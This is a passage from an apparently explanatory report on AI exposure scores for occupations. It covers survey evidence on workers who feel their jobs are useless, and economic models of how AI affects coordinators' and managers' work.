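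Rankings based on a single platform also change over time. Between the first and fifth releases of Claude data, fourteen months apart, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. The share of conversations about computer work rose for part of that time, while the share about office and administrative work fell by about six percentage points. Yin and Ogut attribute these shifts to changes in who was using Claude and for what.

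Another weakness of conversation records, which affects coordination and publicity work, is that classifiers can match a conversation to a task listed for a different occupation. Yin and Ogut cite research by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher in which more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", though only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list this task. When a project coordinator polishes a schedule update with ChatGPT, the conversation may well count towards editors' exposure instead.

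### Simulated workers and a revised rubric

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation instead of a single label. A language model plays a worker who uses a chatbot for a task and lists each step, how long the step normally takes and how much time the chatbot saves. By this measure, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. Claude use is low for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings.

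Breaking tasks into steps could make a big difference to how a coordinator's work is rated. Suppose a status report takes an hour: 30 minutes to get updates from colleagues, 20 to write and 10 to get the manager's approval. A chatbot that cuts the writing to 5 minutes saves a quarter of the hour, less than the half that the 2023 rubric requires for an E1 label. A rater who sees only "prepare status report" would probably think of the writing and label the task E1.

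Wan and colleagues find that, apart from limits common to all chatbots, such as the inability to do physical work, privacy rules and proprietary systems hold back time savings the most. Both are familiar in management and compliance, where the useful facts are in personnel files and clients' records. In the paper's separate tests of answer quality, models' performance varied most on activities that involve instructing or advising people and least on record-keeping, so the choice of model should matter more to a manager who wants advice than to a clerk updating a file. However, a language model graded those answers, and it could judge the advice as written but not whether a colleague would have followed it.

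Mouchel and colleagues stay closer to the 2023 rubric and revise it for AI agents. Seven openly available models rate all 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. Each model must split a task into two to five parts and label the task according to the part that takes the most time, so the coordinator's report would get the label for chasing colleagues. The models also receive information on how often people in the occupation have face-to-face discussions and how much responsibility they have for others' safety, as well as news and research passages about AI and the task.

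The index differs most from the 2023 scores on E2, the label for tasks that need additional software. Mouchel and colleagues vary the credit for these tasks from 0 to 1. At the usual 0.5, fewer workers are exposed under their calibrated index than under the 2023 scores, but at 0, more are. Part of the reason is presumably that the imagined system can now browse the web and use office software through the worker's own account, which moves some tasks from E2 to E1.

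No data can settle how much weight an exposure score should give to software that has not been built. An administrative job full of tasks that depend on the firm's internal databases can therefore score as highly exposed or hardly exposed, and either score would be consistent with everything known about AI.

The team also added the background information and calibrated the scores to Claude use, and these two choices shift exposure toward legal, financial and analytical work and toward higher wages. Calibration has the larger effect and makes the index depend on one company's customers, so the team also publishes an uncalibrated version. The same researchers had argued in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that scores should rest on evidence. They designed the index so that anyone can compare later editions with earlier ones task by task.

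### Workers' own reports of their tasks

O\*NET lists the same tasks for everyone in an occupation, so measures based on it give them all the same score. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) instead uses British surveys in which workers rate how important up to 44 activities are in their own jobs. Nine models estimate how exposed each activity is in each of 25 occupational groups, and the index weights these estimates by the workers' ratings. Two compliance officers at different firms can therefore get different scores.

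Exposure levels differ widely between models, with the share of British jobs scored above 0.5 ranging from under 0.1% to 38%. The models' rankings are much more alike, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Every model ranks the two groups that contain managers, professionals and clerical workers above the two that contain skilled trades, sales, care and manual workers, by an average of 37 percentile points and at least 31.

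Some of the gap between this result and Yin's "barely correlate" must come from what the models were ranking. Henseke and colleagues use 44 broad activities and let a model spread its answer over several labels, while the 2023 rubric forces a single label on each of many thousands of specific tasks. When Henseke and colleagues tried the older format, a model's ratings matched its own ratings in the new format less closely than any two of the nine raters matched each other.

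Correlations across the whole economy are also high largely because they include easy comparisons, such as managers against construction laborers. Comparisons among office jobs are less reliable. Two of the nine raters reverse the order of the two upper groups. Research and development managers rank first overall among 78 occupations, but their rank varies from 1st to 11th depending on the rater. Media professionals, including public relations staff, range from 1st to 15th. The sample has only 18 and 34 workers in these occupations, so survey noise probably adds to the variation.

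Office workers rank highest mainly because they work with text. The four most exposed activities are writing long documents, reading them, staying current in one's field and putting new knowledge to use. Yet workers rate collaboration as the most important kind of activity in their jobs. The 44 activities cover only about a third of working hours, and the index is based on the assumption that the rest of the day is equally exposed. Henseke and colleagues checked this assumption against workers' reports of using AI. The index predicted AI use reasonably well as built, less well if all the missing time counted as unexposed, and barely better than chance if it all counted as exposed.

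Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, the predicted share of workers using AI software rose from 31% to 47% in the fifth of jobs that the index ranks as most exposed and did not rise in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for five measures from before generative AI hardly weakened the link between the index and AI use. This partly answers Rai, because a score that only relabeled older ideas about cognitive work should add little to older indices. Controlling for workers' use of other digital tools weakened the link by about a third, so the index partly measures digital desk work in general.

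### Instability and bias

Henseke and colleagues separate the ways a rating can go wrong with a simple equation. For a given task in a given occupation, rater *r* returns

G(*r*) = G\* + b + δ(*r*) + u(*r*)

G\* is the true exposure, u(*r*) is the rater's own error on that task, δ(*r*) is a bias the rater shares with models from the same company or generation, and b is an error that all raters make. Averaging over many raters shrinks u and δ. In the British data, it raises the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 for one rater to 0.96 for all nine. Averaging has no effect on b, and comparing raters can't reveal b, because b is the same in every answer.

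The split over managers is a difference in δ and u, and it makes a study of managers that relies on Claude alone or Gemini alone fragile. The split doesn't show whether managers' true exposure is close to Claude's scores, close to Gemini's, between them or outside that range. Claude's high scores would be too high if supervision mostly consists of getting people to do things, and Gemini's low scores would be too low if most supervisors spend their days on rosters and reports.

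The outside benchmarks available for checking these scores are weak. The Financial Times notes that scores from GPT-4, the oldest rater, come closest to measured use of AI. Newer models' scores could still turn out to match the use of AI in 2028. Anthropic's usage score is a poor benchmark in any case, because its filter already includes the 2023 ratings. Equitable Growth argues that nobody can know whether the current estimates are correct until there is evidence to compare them with.

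Northwestern University reports that Yin and her co-authors want every study with AI-generated scores to show results from several models. That would expose findings that depend on one model's bias, and it takes little extra effort. But they also call the method circular, since AI is being used to measure its own reach, and adding models doesn't fix that. Henseke and colleagues suggest that the models could share an error because they were probably all trained on the same published debate about which jobs AI can do. If that debate treats management as just the documents it produces, every model may have picked up the same mistake.

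## What workers say about the usefulness of their jobs

Exposure scores come from raters who look at a list of tasks. Workers know things about their jobs that no list records, and survey researchers have been asking them since 1989 whether their work is useful. The answers seem to offer a quick way to assess work that is hard to measure. If coordinators or compliance officers say that nobody needs what they do, their employers may seem likely to automate the work or drop it.

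### Graeber's theory

The anthropologist David Graeber made the best-known case for listening to these workers, in a 2013 essay and a 2018 book, *Bullshit Jobs*. He defined a bullshit job as paid work "so completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious" that even the employee can't justify it but feels obliged to pretend otherwise. Low pay and hard conditions don't make a job bullshit by this definition. Graeber thought that cleaners and bus drivers often have bad jobs but know their work is useful, while corporate lawyers are well paid but suspect their work is pointless.

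He described five types:

- Flunkies make someone else look or feel important, as some receptionists and doormen do.
- Goons pressure or mislead people on an employer's behalf, and employers want them largely because rivals have them. Lobbyists are an example.
- Duct tapers keep patching a problem that the organization could fix for good.
- Box tickers let an organization claim to be doing something that it isn't doing.
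- Taskmasters supervise people who need no supervision, or invent work for them.

Graeber's list of useless occupations includes public relations specialists. A skeptic might call a compliance officer a "box ticker," and a "taskmaster" is a coordinator nobody needs. Employers may well create posts for show, or keep their written rules separate from daily practice, but Graeber's evidence came from employees.

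His explanation was that a growing share of wealth comes from finance rather than from making things, so the rich have less reason to invest in production and more reason to keep retainers, as feudal lords did. Student debt, he argued, then pushes graduates into these office jobs. If he was right, useless jobs should be common, growing in number, and concentrated in finance, law, marketing and administration.

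Graeber accepted that nobody can calculate the social value of a job, and took workers' word for it instead. *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2021) quotes him as writing that it is "safe to assume the worker knows best". He relied on a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37% of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world and another 13% didn't know.

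He then added the jobs that exist to support useless ones, such as cleaning an office where nobody does anything useful. He wrote that if 37% of the remaining 63% are of this kind, the total is slightly over half, but the correct figure is 60%. Soffia and colleagues object that this step breaks his own rule that workers are the best judges of whether their jobs are useful. Under that rule, cleaners who find their jobs pointless are already among the 37%, and the others have useful jobs.

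### Three surveys from 2015

Three studies have tested the theory on much better samples than Graeber's correspondents, many of whom wrote to him because they liked his essay. Dur and van Lent, in *Socially Useless Jobs*, used an international survey of attitudes to work. Soffia and colleagues used the European Working Conditions Survey, which is conducted in people's homes, and left out the self-employed. Walo (2023), in *‘Bullshit’ After All?*, used an American survey of an online panel.

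| Study | What respondents judged | Sample, 2015 | Counted as useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dur and van Lent | "My job is useful to society" | More than 27,000 workers in 37 countries | 8% (disagreed) |
| Soffia and colleagues | How often they feel they are doing useful work | 29,784 employees in 28 EU countries | 4.8% (rarely or never) |
| Walo | How often they feel they are doing useful work and having a positive impact on community and society | 1,811 US workers | 19% (rarely or never) |

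In Dur and van Lent's sample, another 17% neither agreed nor disagreed. Including them, as Graeber included YouGov's "don't know" answers, gives 25%, half of Graeber's estimate.

British survey answers from 2015 varied widely with the wording of the question. In the UK and Ireland, 5.6% of employees said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work. About 10% of British workers disagreed that their job was useful to society, and 37% told YouGov that it made no meaningful contribution to the world. The share is more than six times higher when the job has to benefit the world than when it can benefit anyone. A logistics coordinator who saves colleagues an hour every day could reasonably answer each question differently. Soffia and colleagues also cite an analysis by Dekker, who found that 9% of British workers doubted the importance of their work, but those answers probably also reflect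 self-esteem and status.

No single wording is right for testing Graeber's theory. Soffia and colleagues defend the European question because Graeber used the word "useful" throughout his writing and didn't require a job to make the world a better place. But his definition also covers pernicious jobs. A lobbyist who wins favors for a client can feel useful and still think society would be better off without lobbyists. Dur and van Lent's question would pick up that view, but the European question wouldn't.

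Walo's 19% is four times the European figure, and several differences could explain the gap. The American survey asked about useful work in almost the same words as the European one, but it also asked about a positive impact on community and society, which is a harder standard to meet. The University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless* attributes the 19% to both questions in its text but only to the impact question in a caption. If most of the 19% comes from the impact question, wording may explain much of the gap. American workers may also actually be more likely to feel their jobs are useless.

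The survey method could also affect the answers, since it is probably easier to say that one's job is pointless on a web form than to an interviewer at home. Graeber's defenders could add that, by his definition, people in bullshit jobs feel they have to pretend their jobs are not pointless, which could hide many useless jobs from interviewers. But this would rescue his ranking of occupations only if office workers pretended more than laborers did.

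### No sign of growth

Graeber believed that the share of useless jobs was rising fast. The surveys don't support him, although three of the published figures were wrong.

Dur and van Lent originally reported that the share of workers who disagreed that their job was useful was 6% in 1989, 10% in 1997, 6% in 2005 and 8% in 2015. Joanna Syrda of the University of Bath then found errors in their code, which had counted people who skipped the question in 1989 and 2005 as agreeing. Dur and van Lent (2019), in *Corrigendum*, give the correct figures as 12% for 1989 and 10% for 2005. The corrected series drifts downward, but the set of countries changed between waves. After adjusting for that, the shares in 1997 and 2005 look similar to 1989, and the share in 2015 is 1.7 percentage points lower. Dur and van Lent still see no clear trend.

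Soffia and colleagues report a steadier fall, from 7.8% in 2005 to 5.5% in 2010 and 4.8% in 2015. However, their table has 1,541 useless jobs among 21,536 employees in 2005, which is 7.2%. The table must be right, because it shows 7.2% for men and 7.1% for women, and the overall share can't be higher than both. The share still fell, but by less than the text of the article suggests.

Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, has published a newer wave of the European survey, *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, in which 85% of workers said they find their work useful always or most of the time. The other 15% includes people who answered "sometimes", whom Soffia and colleagues counted as having useful jobs, so the figure doesn't show that the share of workers in useless jobs has tripled. The pattern across sectors has hardly changed. Health and education still have by far the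 highest shares of workers who feel useful, and commerce, hospitality and industry have the lowest.

### Which workers feel useless

Graeber's theory fits the European data least well in its predictions about occupations. Soffia and colleagues rank 37 broad groups by the share of workers who rarely or never feel useful. Laborers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport have the highest share, at 15.2%, followed by assemblers (11.8%) and farm laborers (11.2%). The shares are 9.7% for refuse workers and 8.1% for cleaners, both of whom Graeber considered obviously useful. Among business and administration professionals, a group that includes accountants, management consultants and publicists, the share is 1.9%. No group reaches the 20% to 50% that Graeber had assumed.

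Dur and van Lent found that managers were no more likely than other workers to call their job useless. That estimate is less reliable than the 2015 results because it pools all four waves, and one of the coding errors affected who counted as a manager in 1989. Public-sector workers were about six percentage points less likely than private-sector workers to call their job useless.

The twenty occupations with the most useless jobs include assemblers and laborers, at close to 14%, as well as finance managers, purchasing and insurance agents, and "sales, marketing, and public relations professionals", all above 14%. In the international classification of occupations, marketing and public relations professionals belong to the group that is at 1.9% in Soffia's ranking. Both figures could be accurate, since a publicist may feel useful to clients every day but doubt that the work benefits society.

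Walo's raw American figures look more like the European ones. *New research validates “bullshit jobs” theory* (Dolan, 2023) reports that transport and material-moving workers were the most likely to call their jobs useless, at 31.7%, and education and library workers the least likely, at 4.6%. When Walo compared workers with similar amounts of routine, autonomy and good management, the occupations that Graeber named moved to the top of the ranking. The University of Zurich reports that business, finance and sales workers were more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs useless. Managers were 1.9 times as likely, and office assistants 1.6 times. Law was the only occupation Graeber named that showed no statistically significant effect.

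Two imaginary workers illustrate the reversal. A truck driver has a rigid schedule and a boss who never listens, and feels useless. An insurance agent has variety, freedom and a considerate boss, but feels almost as useless. The driver's occupation looks worse in the raw data. But most people with working conditions as good as the agent's feel useful, so working conditions can explain the driver's doubts but not the agent's. Walo's adjusted figures measure this unexplained part.

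The figures for individual occupations are noisy because the 1,811 people worked in 21 occupations, an average of about 86 per occupation, of whom perhaps 16 felt their jobs were useless. Walo told Dolan that the article "cannot prove that certain types of work are truly useless".

Soffia and colleagues explain perceived uselessness mainly by how people are treated at work. They draw on Marx's idea of alienation, which they take to mean that people lose the sense of doing something worthwhile when they can't use and develop their abilities. Of nearly 60 job features, having a boss who respects the worker as a person was the most closely related to feeling useful, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Being able to apply one's own ideas was almost as closely related, and having enough time to do the job was slightly less so.

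These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.32 means that respect from the boss is associated with about a tenth of the variation in the answers. The cause is also uncertain, since people who feel low may judge both the boss and the job harshly. Dur and van Lent found no link between the quality of a country's manufacturing management and its share of useless manufacturing jobs, although national averages for 14 countries are a crude measure of whether people have bad bosses.

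Walo's results confirm that alienation matters, so he and Soffia's team disagree mostly about what remains to be explained after accounting for it. The European article doesn't settle this, because its ranking of occupations doesn't adjust for working conditions.

### Perceived uselessness and exposure

The European ranking and the ILO's exposure index use the same international classification of occupations. The index scores each occupation as the average of its task scores, which range from 0 to 1. Gmyrek charts the index for detailed occupations in *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*. For the comparison below, this report calculated the simple average of the ILO's scores for the detailed occupations in each of ten broad groups and set it beside Soffia's percentage for that group.

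| Occupational group | Rarely or never feel useful, 2015 | ILO exposure, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching professionals | 1.7% | 0.33 |
| Business and administration professionals | 1.9% | 0.49 |
| Administrative and commercial managers | 2.5% | 0.39 |
| General and keyboard clerks | 2.8% | 0.63 |
| Business and administration associate professionals | 3.6% | 0.46 |
| Customer services clerks | 6.1% | 0.52 |
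| Numerical and material recording clerks | 7.2% | 0.53 |
| Sales workers | 7.7% | 0.36 |
| Cleaners and helpers | 8.1% | 0.12 |
| Laborers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport | 15.2% | 0.14 |

Groups whose workers feel useless more often tend to have lower AI exposure scores, but the relationship is weak. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is −0.35 for the groups compared here and −0.37 for all 37 groups, so the choice of groups doesn't explain the result. Manual workers are the main reason, because they feel useless more often than anyone else and a language model can do very little of their work.

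Among the 19 groups of managers, professionals, technicians and clerks, the relationship changes sign, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Most kinds of clerk are both more exposed and more likely to feel useless than doctors, teachers or chief executives. General and keyboard clerks are an exception. They have the highest exposure of all 37 groups, but 2.8% of them feel useless, well below the European average of 4.8%. This is presumably because typists and secretaries can see who needs their work.

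The 0.64 needs some caution because the ILO published its scores ten years after the survey and the groups are very broad. One group, numerical and material recording clerks, includes both bookkeeping clerks, who score 0.64, and stock clerks, who score 0.37. The data don't show which of the two consider their jobs useless. The averages also give rare and common occupations the same weight.

Most of the jobs whose output is hard to define are in the upper half of the table. Public relations professionals are in the 1.9% group, and government licensing officials, who do much of what American compliance officers do, are in the 3.6% group. Both have an ILO score of 0.43, well below a bookkeeping clerk's. However, the human raters of 2023 ranked American public relations specialists fourth among all occupations for exposure, so their score depends heavily on the index used. By the European question,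 people in these jobs feel useful more often than the average worker, and their exposure is moderate to high.

Walo's adjusted result brings the rankings for perceived uselessness and AI exposure closer together. Finance, sales, management and office support move to the top of the first, and finance and office support are also near the top of the second. In the ILO's exposure index, securities dealers score 0.63, financial analysts 0.62 and general office clerks 0.60. The match is still loose, because office assistants have the smallest excess of perceived uselessness of Walo's four groups but some of the highest exposure scores. Managers see their jobs as useless more often than office assistants do, but their exposure scores are middling.

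An adjusted figure also estimates how useless a job would feel if its conditions were like everyone else's, but an employer thinking about replacing people has to deal with the actual job. A fair comparison would adjust the exposure scores for routine and autonomy too. Since Rai found that exposure scores mostly follow the cognitive content of jobs, that adjustment could change the order of the scores a good deal. Walo's result therefore weakens the claim that uselessness is a problem of manual work, but it is not good evidence that exposed jobs are useless.

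### Task by task

One person can find some tasks worthwhile and others pointless, a difference that occupational averages don't show. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked 202 American workers about 171 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, and each person rated only tasks they knew well. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording patients' vital signs.

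The researchers measured pointlessness by asking workers how much they agreed with five statements about a task: it feels pointless, nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, it doesn't contribute to the organization's goals, they would be embarrassed to explain it to an outsider, and they do it only "to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances". The answers correlated strongly enough for the researchers to combine them into a single score.

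Workers were keener to hand over tasks that they found pointless. When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, workers rated their desire for an AI to do it completely 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. They also rated its need for human involvement 0.22 points lower. These ratings reflect workers' preferences and opinions. Ghia and colleagues didn't measure whether anybody used AI for the tasks or whether AI could do them well.

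Among the examples, the tasks that felt least pointless to workers included coordination, such as planning fundraising events and conferring with colleagues to schedule lessons. The most pointless included compliance work, such as processing loan applications and preparing legal documents. Coordination tended to feel worthwhile even though its results are hard to count, whereas loan applications are easy to count and processing them felt pointless.

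Compliance tasks score high on this scale partly because of its definition, since people who do something for a regulator will tend to agree that they do it to satisfy bureaucracy. Ghia and colleagues warn that a task may feel meaningless and still serve compliance or accountability. They suggest letting AI do such tasks where it can do so reliably, rather than abolishing them.

A second paper, *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), covers the same workers and tasks. It measures exposure with an index based on patents and treats the top quarter of tasks as exposed. Workers associated the exposed tasks with creativity, novelty, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact and relationships. If this is right, inventors have been targeting work that people enjoy, while workers would rather give up the paperwork.

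It is unclear how far the finding extends. Ranjit and colleagues used language models to simulate workers' ratings for about 10,000 further tasks, after checking the models' ratings against the human answers. Their exposure measure also matters because Webb's patent-based scores had almost no correlation with the 2023 ratings. Under a rubric based on time saved on writing, much of the paperwork would probably count as exposed too.

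### What the answers can stand in for

Whether workers feel useless is a poor guide to whether their output is hard to define. Laborers feel useless more often than any other group of workers in Europe, even though a warehouse manager can count the boxes they move. Only 1.7% of teachers rarely or never feel useful, although what they add to a child's life is hard to measure. Choosing jobs by these survey answers would therefore pick out assembly-line work rather than the jobs whose value a task list misses.

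A worker's opinion of a job's usefulness is also an unreliable measure of the job's value to an employer. Graeber's claim that the worker knows best is most plausible for someone who can see what happens to the work, such as a clerk whose reports come back unopened. It is least plausible in a large organization, where a compliance officer may never learn that a record kept three years ago has just saved the firm from a fine. Soffia and colleagues argue that a bad workplace can also keep people from seeing the real value of what they do. A publicist may make the opposite mistake and feel useful because clients are grateful, even if the campaign changed nobody's mind.

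The answers do reflect how people feel about staying in the job. In Dur and van Lent's 2015 data, half the workers who called their job useless said that having a useful job was important to them. These workers were much less satisfied than similar workers with similar pay, and said they were more likely to look for another employer within a year.

If people who find their work pointless leave sooner, a firm with a capable AI system could shrink a department without layoffs by not replacing them. Given Ghia's finding about which tasks workers would gladly give away, this would make dull administrative posts more likely to disappear than coordination posts with the same exposure score. The three large surveys can't test this because their respondents answered in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

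## Jobs that coordinate other people's work

Researchers who follow managers through the working day mostly see them talking to people. For *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973), the management scholar Henry Mintzberg observed five chief executives for a week each. Conversation, mostly in scheduled meetings, took up 78% of their time and desk work 22%. Half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes. Factory foremen changed activities even more often. In a study from the 1950s, 56 foremen averaged 583 activities per eight-hour shift, or about one every 50 seconds. Meetings still filled most of chief executives' time after e-mail became common. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria, who tracked 27 chief executives for about three months each, reported in 2018 that meetings took up 72% of their working time.

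Mintzberg sorted what he saw into ten roles. Some concern information, such as tracking events and passing on news. Others concern decisions, such as allocating resources, negotiating, and handling disturbances like a supplier breaking a contract. Most of these studies followed people with the authority to give orders, so the exact shares may not carry over to a project coordinator. But a coordinator without that authority has to persuade people, which probably takes at least as much talking.

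O\*NET's task list for project management specialists covers plans, schedules and progress reports but includes little about settling disputes between teams or getting people to keep their promises. Raters can disagree over how to read the few entries of that kind.

A coordinator can therefore get a high exposure score mainly for work on documents. Economists have recently proposed two models of what happens to the rest of the job when AI takes over the exposed part.

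### When AI takes over runs of adjacent steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as an ordered sequence of steps. A worker can do each step by hand or with AI. With AI, the worker writes the prompt, checks the result and tries again until it is right. If each attempt takes *t* minutes of the worker's time and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time for the step is *t*/*q* minutes.

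AI can also do several adjacent steps, called a chain, in one go. The worker checks only the final result, so a longer chain doesn't take longer to check, but it is more likely to fail because every step has to come out right. The expected time for a chain is the checking time for its last step divided by the product of all its steps' success probabilities.

The numbers below come from one of the paper's examples. The steps are an illustration, a coordinator's Friday status report.

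| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes per AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the week's updates | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Decide which promised dates to believe | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Write the report | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, the coordinator should do the first two by hand and leave the writing to AI, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. AI then decides which dates to believe, even though it is bad at this, because handing that step to a person would break the chain. An exposure score that counted the middle step as unexposed would be too low for this job.

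The result depends on the coordinator recognizing a failed attempt. The chain succeeds about 26% of the time, so the coordinator would reject roughly three drafts before accepting one. In many jobs a failure is obvious, because the code doesn't run or the totals don't match, but a status report that relies on a supplier's false promise looks just like an accurate one. A coordinator who accepted the first draft would spend four minutes on it, and about three reports in four would contain a mistake. Worse checking would therefore make the time saved look larger. The model assumes that checking always works, so it leaves out this case, which matters a great deal for jobs with unclear output.

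The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves, even when the exposure score is the same. Another of the paper's examples is a workflow with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 units of time. If the two steps AI does fairly well come one after the other, AI can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24.

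In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues compared lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand AI a whole block of preparation, but a tutor's preparation is mixed in with questions and answers, so a tutor can hand over less at once. They added that AI might take over tutoring once it could handle the whole exchange. A coordinator's day of nine-minute activities looks more like tutoring. Under the model, a high score therefore probably overstates how much AI a coordinator will use for now, and that use could later rise abruptly.

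To test these ideas, the researchers needed the order in which people do their tasks, which O\*NET doesn't record. They had a language model order the tasks of 872 occupations, and they also used 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had already ordered. They matched both to records of what people do with Claude. Steps done with AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance, but the runs of consecutive AI steps were short, averaging 1.45 steps for the occupations and 1.16 for the processes. People were about five percentage points more likely to use AI for a task when a neighboring task was done with AI, after accounting for the type of occupation or activity.

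The evidence on scattered steps is weaker. In the business processes, AI did a smaller share of the work when the exposed steps were more scattered. In the occupations, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, although the February version of the paper had reported a substantial one. Data quality may explain why the occupations differed from the business processes, since a language model guessed the order of the occupations' tasks. But exposure scores are averages for occupations, so nobody can yet use this research to correct the score for project coordinators.

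#### Hand-offs between workers

Over a longer period, firms can also change which tasks belong to which job. Splitting work among specialists saves on wages, because a firm doesn't have to pay anyone for skills they aren't using. However, each split creates a hand-off, in which one worker explains to the next what has been done and why. In the model, the cost of a job is the total skill it requires multiplied by the total time it takes, including the hand-off at the end.

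One of the paper's examples has three tasks that require skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. A hand-off takes 3 units after the first task and 0.5 after the second. If three people do one task each, the cost is 3 × 4 + 1 × 2.5 + 2 × 2 = 18.5. If one person does the first two tasks and another does the third, the cost is 4 × 3.5 + 2 × 2 = 18, which is the cheapest arrangement.

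Now suppose AI halves the time every hand-off takes, for instance by summarizing what the previous worker did. Three separate workers would cost 13.75, against 17 for the combined job, so the firm would split the work. Total hand-off time would rise from 0.5 to 1.75 units even though each hand-off would be quicker, because there would be more of them, including the difficult one the firm used to avoid.

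Workers in this model hand off their own work without a coordinator. But if firms with many hand-offs need coordinators, the example shows how AI that makes coordination easier could increase the demand for coordination. Demirer and colleagues say that AI could make jobs broader or narrower, depending on how much it reduces the skill and time the work requires and how much coordination remains.

### When the remaining tasks gain value

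In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) start from a different kind of dependence between tasks. In an O-ring job, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly reduces the value of all the others. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

The aleximas newsletter, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the model. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is the worker's productivity *a* multiplied by the hours spent on it. Output is then (*ah*/*n*)*ⁿ*. If AI takes over *k* tasks and does them at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining *n* − *k* tasks, and output becomes

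θ*ᵏ* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))*ⁿ*⁻*ᵏ*

Suppose a coordinator spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks: reports, schedules, settling disputes and getting suppliers to deliver on time. Output is the product of the four tasks' quality. Each starts at 1, so output is 1. AI then takes over the reports and schedules at a quality of 0.8. The coordinator now has 20 hours for each of the other two tasks, and their quality doubles. Output rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 2.56. Even if AI's quality were only 0.5, output would still be 1.

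Half of this coordinator's tasks are exposed, so a linear score would treat half the job as affected. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices will overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. In his essay for EIG, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and can focus more on a difficult negotiation.

The gain depends on extra time improving the remaining work, which is plausible for a coordinator who has been rushing between disputes. But many disputes need only one good conversation, and ten more hours won't improve it. If the quality of the two human tasks stopped rising at 1.2, output would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 0.92, slightly less than before AI. The coordinator would also have 16 spare hours, which the employer might fill with a second project and so hire one fewer coordinator.

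Even when output per worker rises, employment depends on demand. The aleximas newsletter uses a calculator factory as an example. If ten workers each start making ten calculators a day instead of one, and customers don't want more calculators, the factory needs only one worker. Lower prices can save the jobs if they lead customers to buy enough additional calculators.

Partial automation can also give employers more reason to automate the last few tasks. An employer that automates one task out of twenty still has to pay the worker, but automating the last task saves the whole salary. A coordinator could therefore become steadily more valuable until AI can also handle disputes, and then suddenly lose the job.

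Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, tried to estimate who would gain and lose within exposed occupations. They inferred people's skills from their wages and choice of occupation in a long-running US survey, then simulated the automation of the most exposed tasks. In the simulation, office and administrative workers who were best at processing information left and earned less, while those who were good at coordination and dealing with customers stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who moved into these jobs because the jobs no longer required skill at paperwork.

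These are projections, and the model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it can't show how many office jobs would remain. The results support the O-ring prediction that coordination skills gain value, but they also suggest that coordinators would face more competition from newcomers.

### Fewer staff need fewer managers

A manager's job also depends on how many people there are to manage. Suppose a department has 40 staff and one manager for every eight of them, so it needs five managers. If AI lets 20 people do the same work, the department needs 2.5 managers, or two if each now manages ten people. With two managers, three of the five jobs are gone, although the managers' tasks and exposure scores haven't changed. The scores would understate the risk to these jobs even if every rating of the managers' tasks were correct.

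The smaller staff accounts for 2.5 of the three lost jobs. The remaining half a job depends on how much attention each employee needs. A manager who works 40 hours a week can spend five hours on each of eight direct reports, but only four on each of ten.

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models how far this can go. He divides the time a manager spends on each employee into a routine part, which AI can reduce, and a minimum for decisions that still need a person. In a newsroom, for example, AI can draft short news items, but an editor has to decide whether to run a contested story. The time per employee is

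*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + γ*K*)

where *c*₀ is the time without AI, *f* is the minimum, *K* is the amount of AI the firm has and γ is how effective it is. The largest team one person can manage is 1/*c*, with the time measured as a share of the manager's week. If two of the five hours per employee are irreducible, no manager can have more than 20 direct reports, however good the AI becomes. If nothing is irreducible, there is no limit. Farach assumes the minimum and doesn't measure it, so the model shows what to look for in firms and doesn't predict how many managers they will need.

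Halving the staff may not halve the managers' work. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models organizations in which workers refer difficult problems to experts above them. It predicts that as AI improves, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises. In one version of the model, early automation reduces the need for front-line staff, but the experts have about as much work as before.

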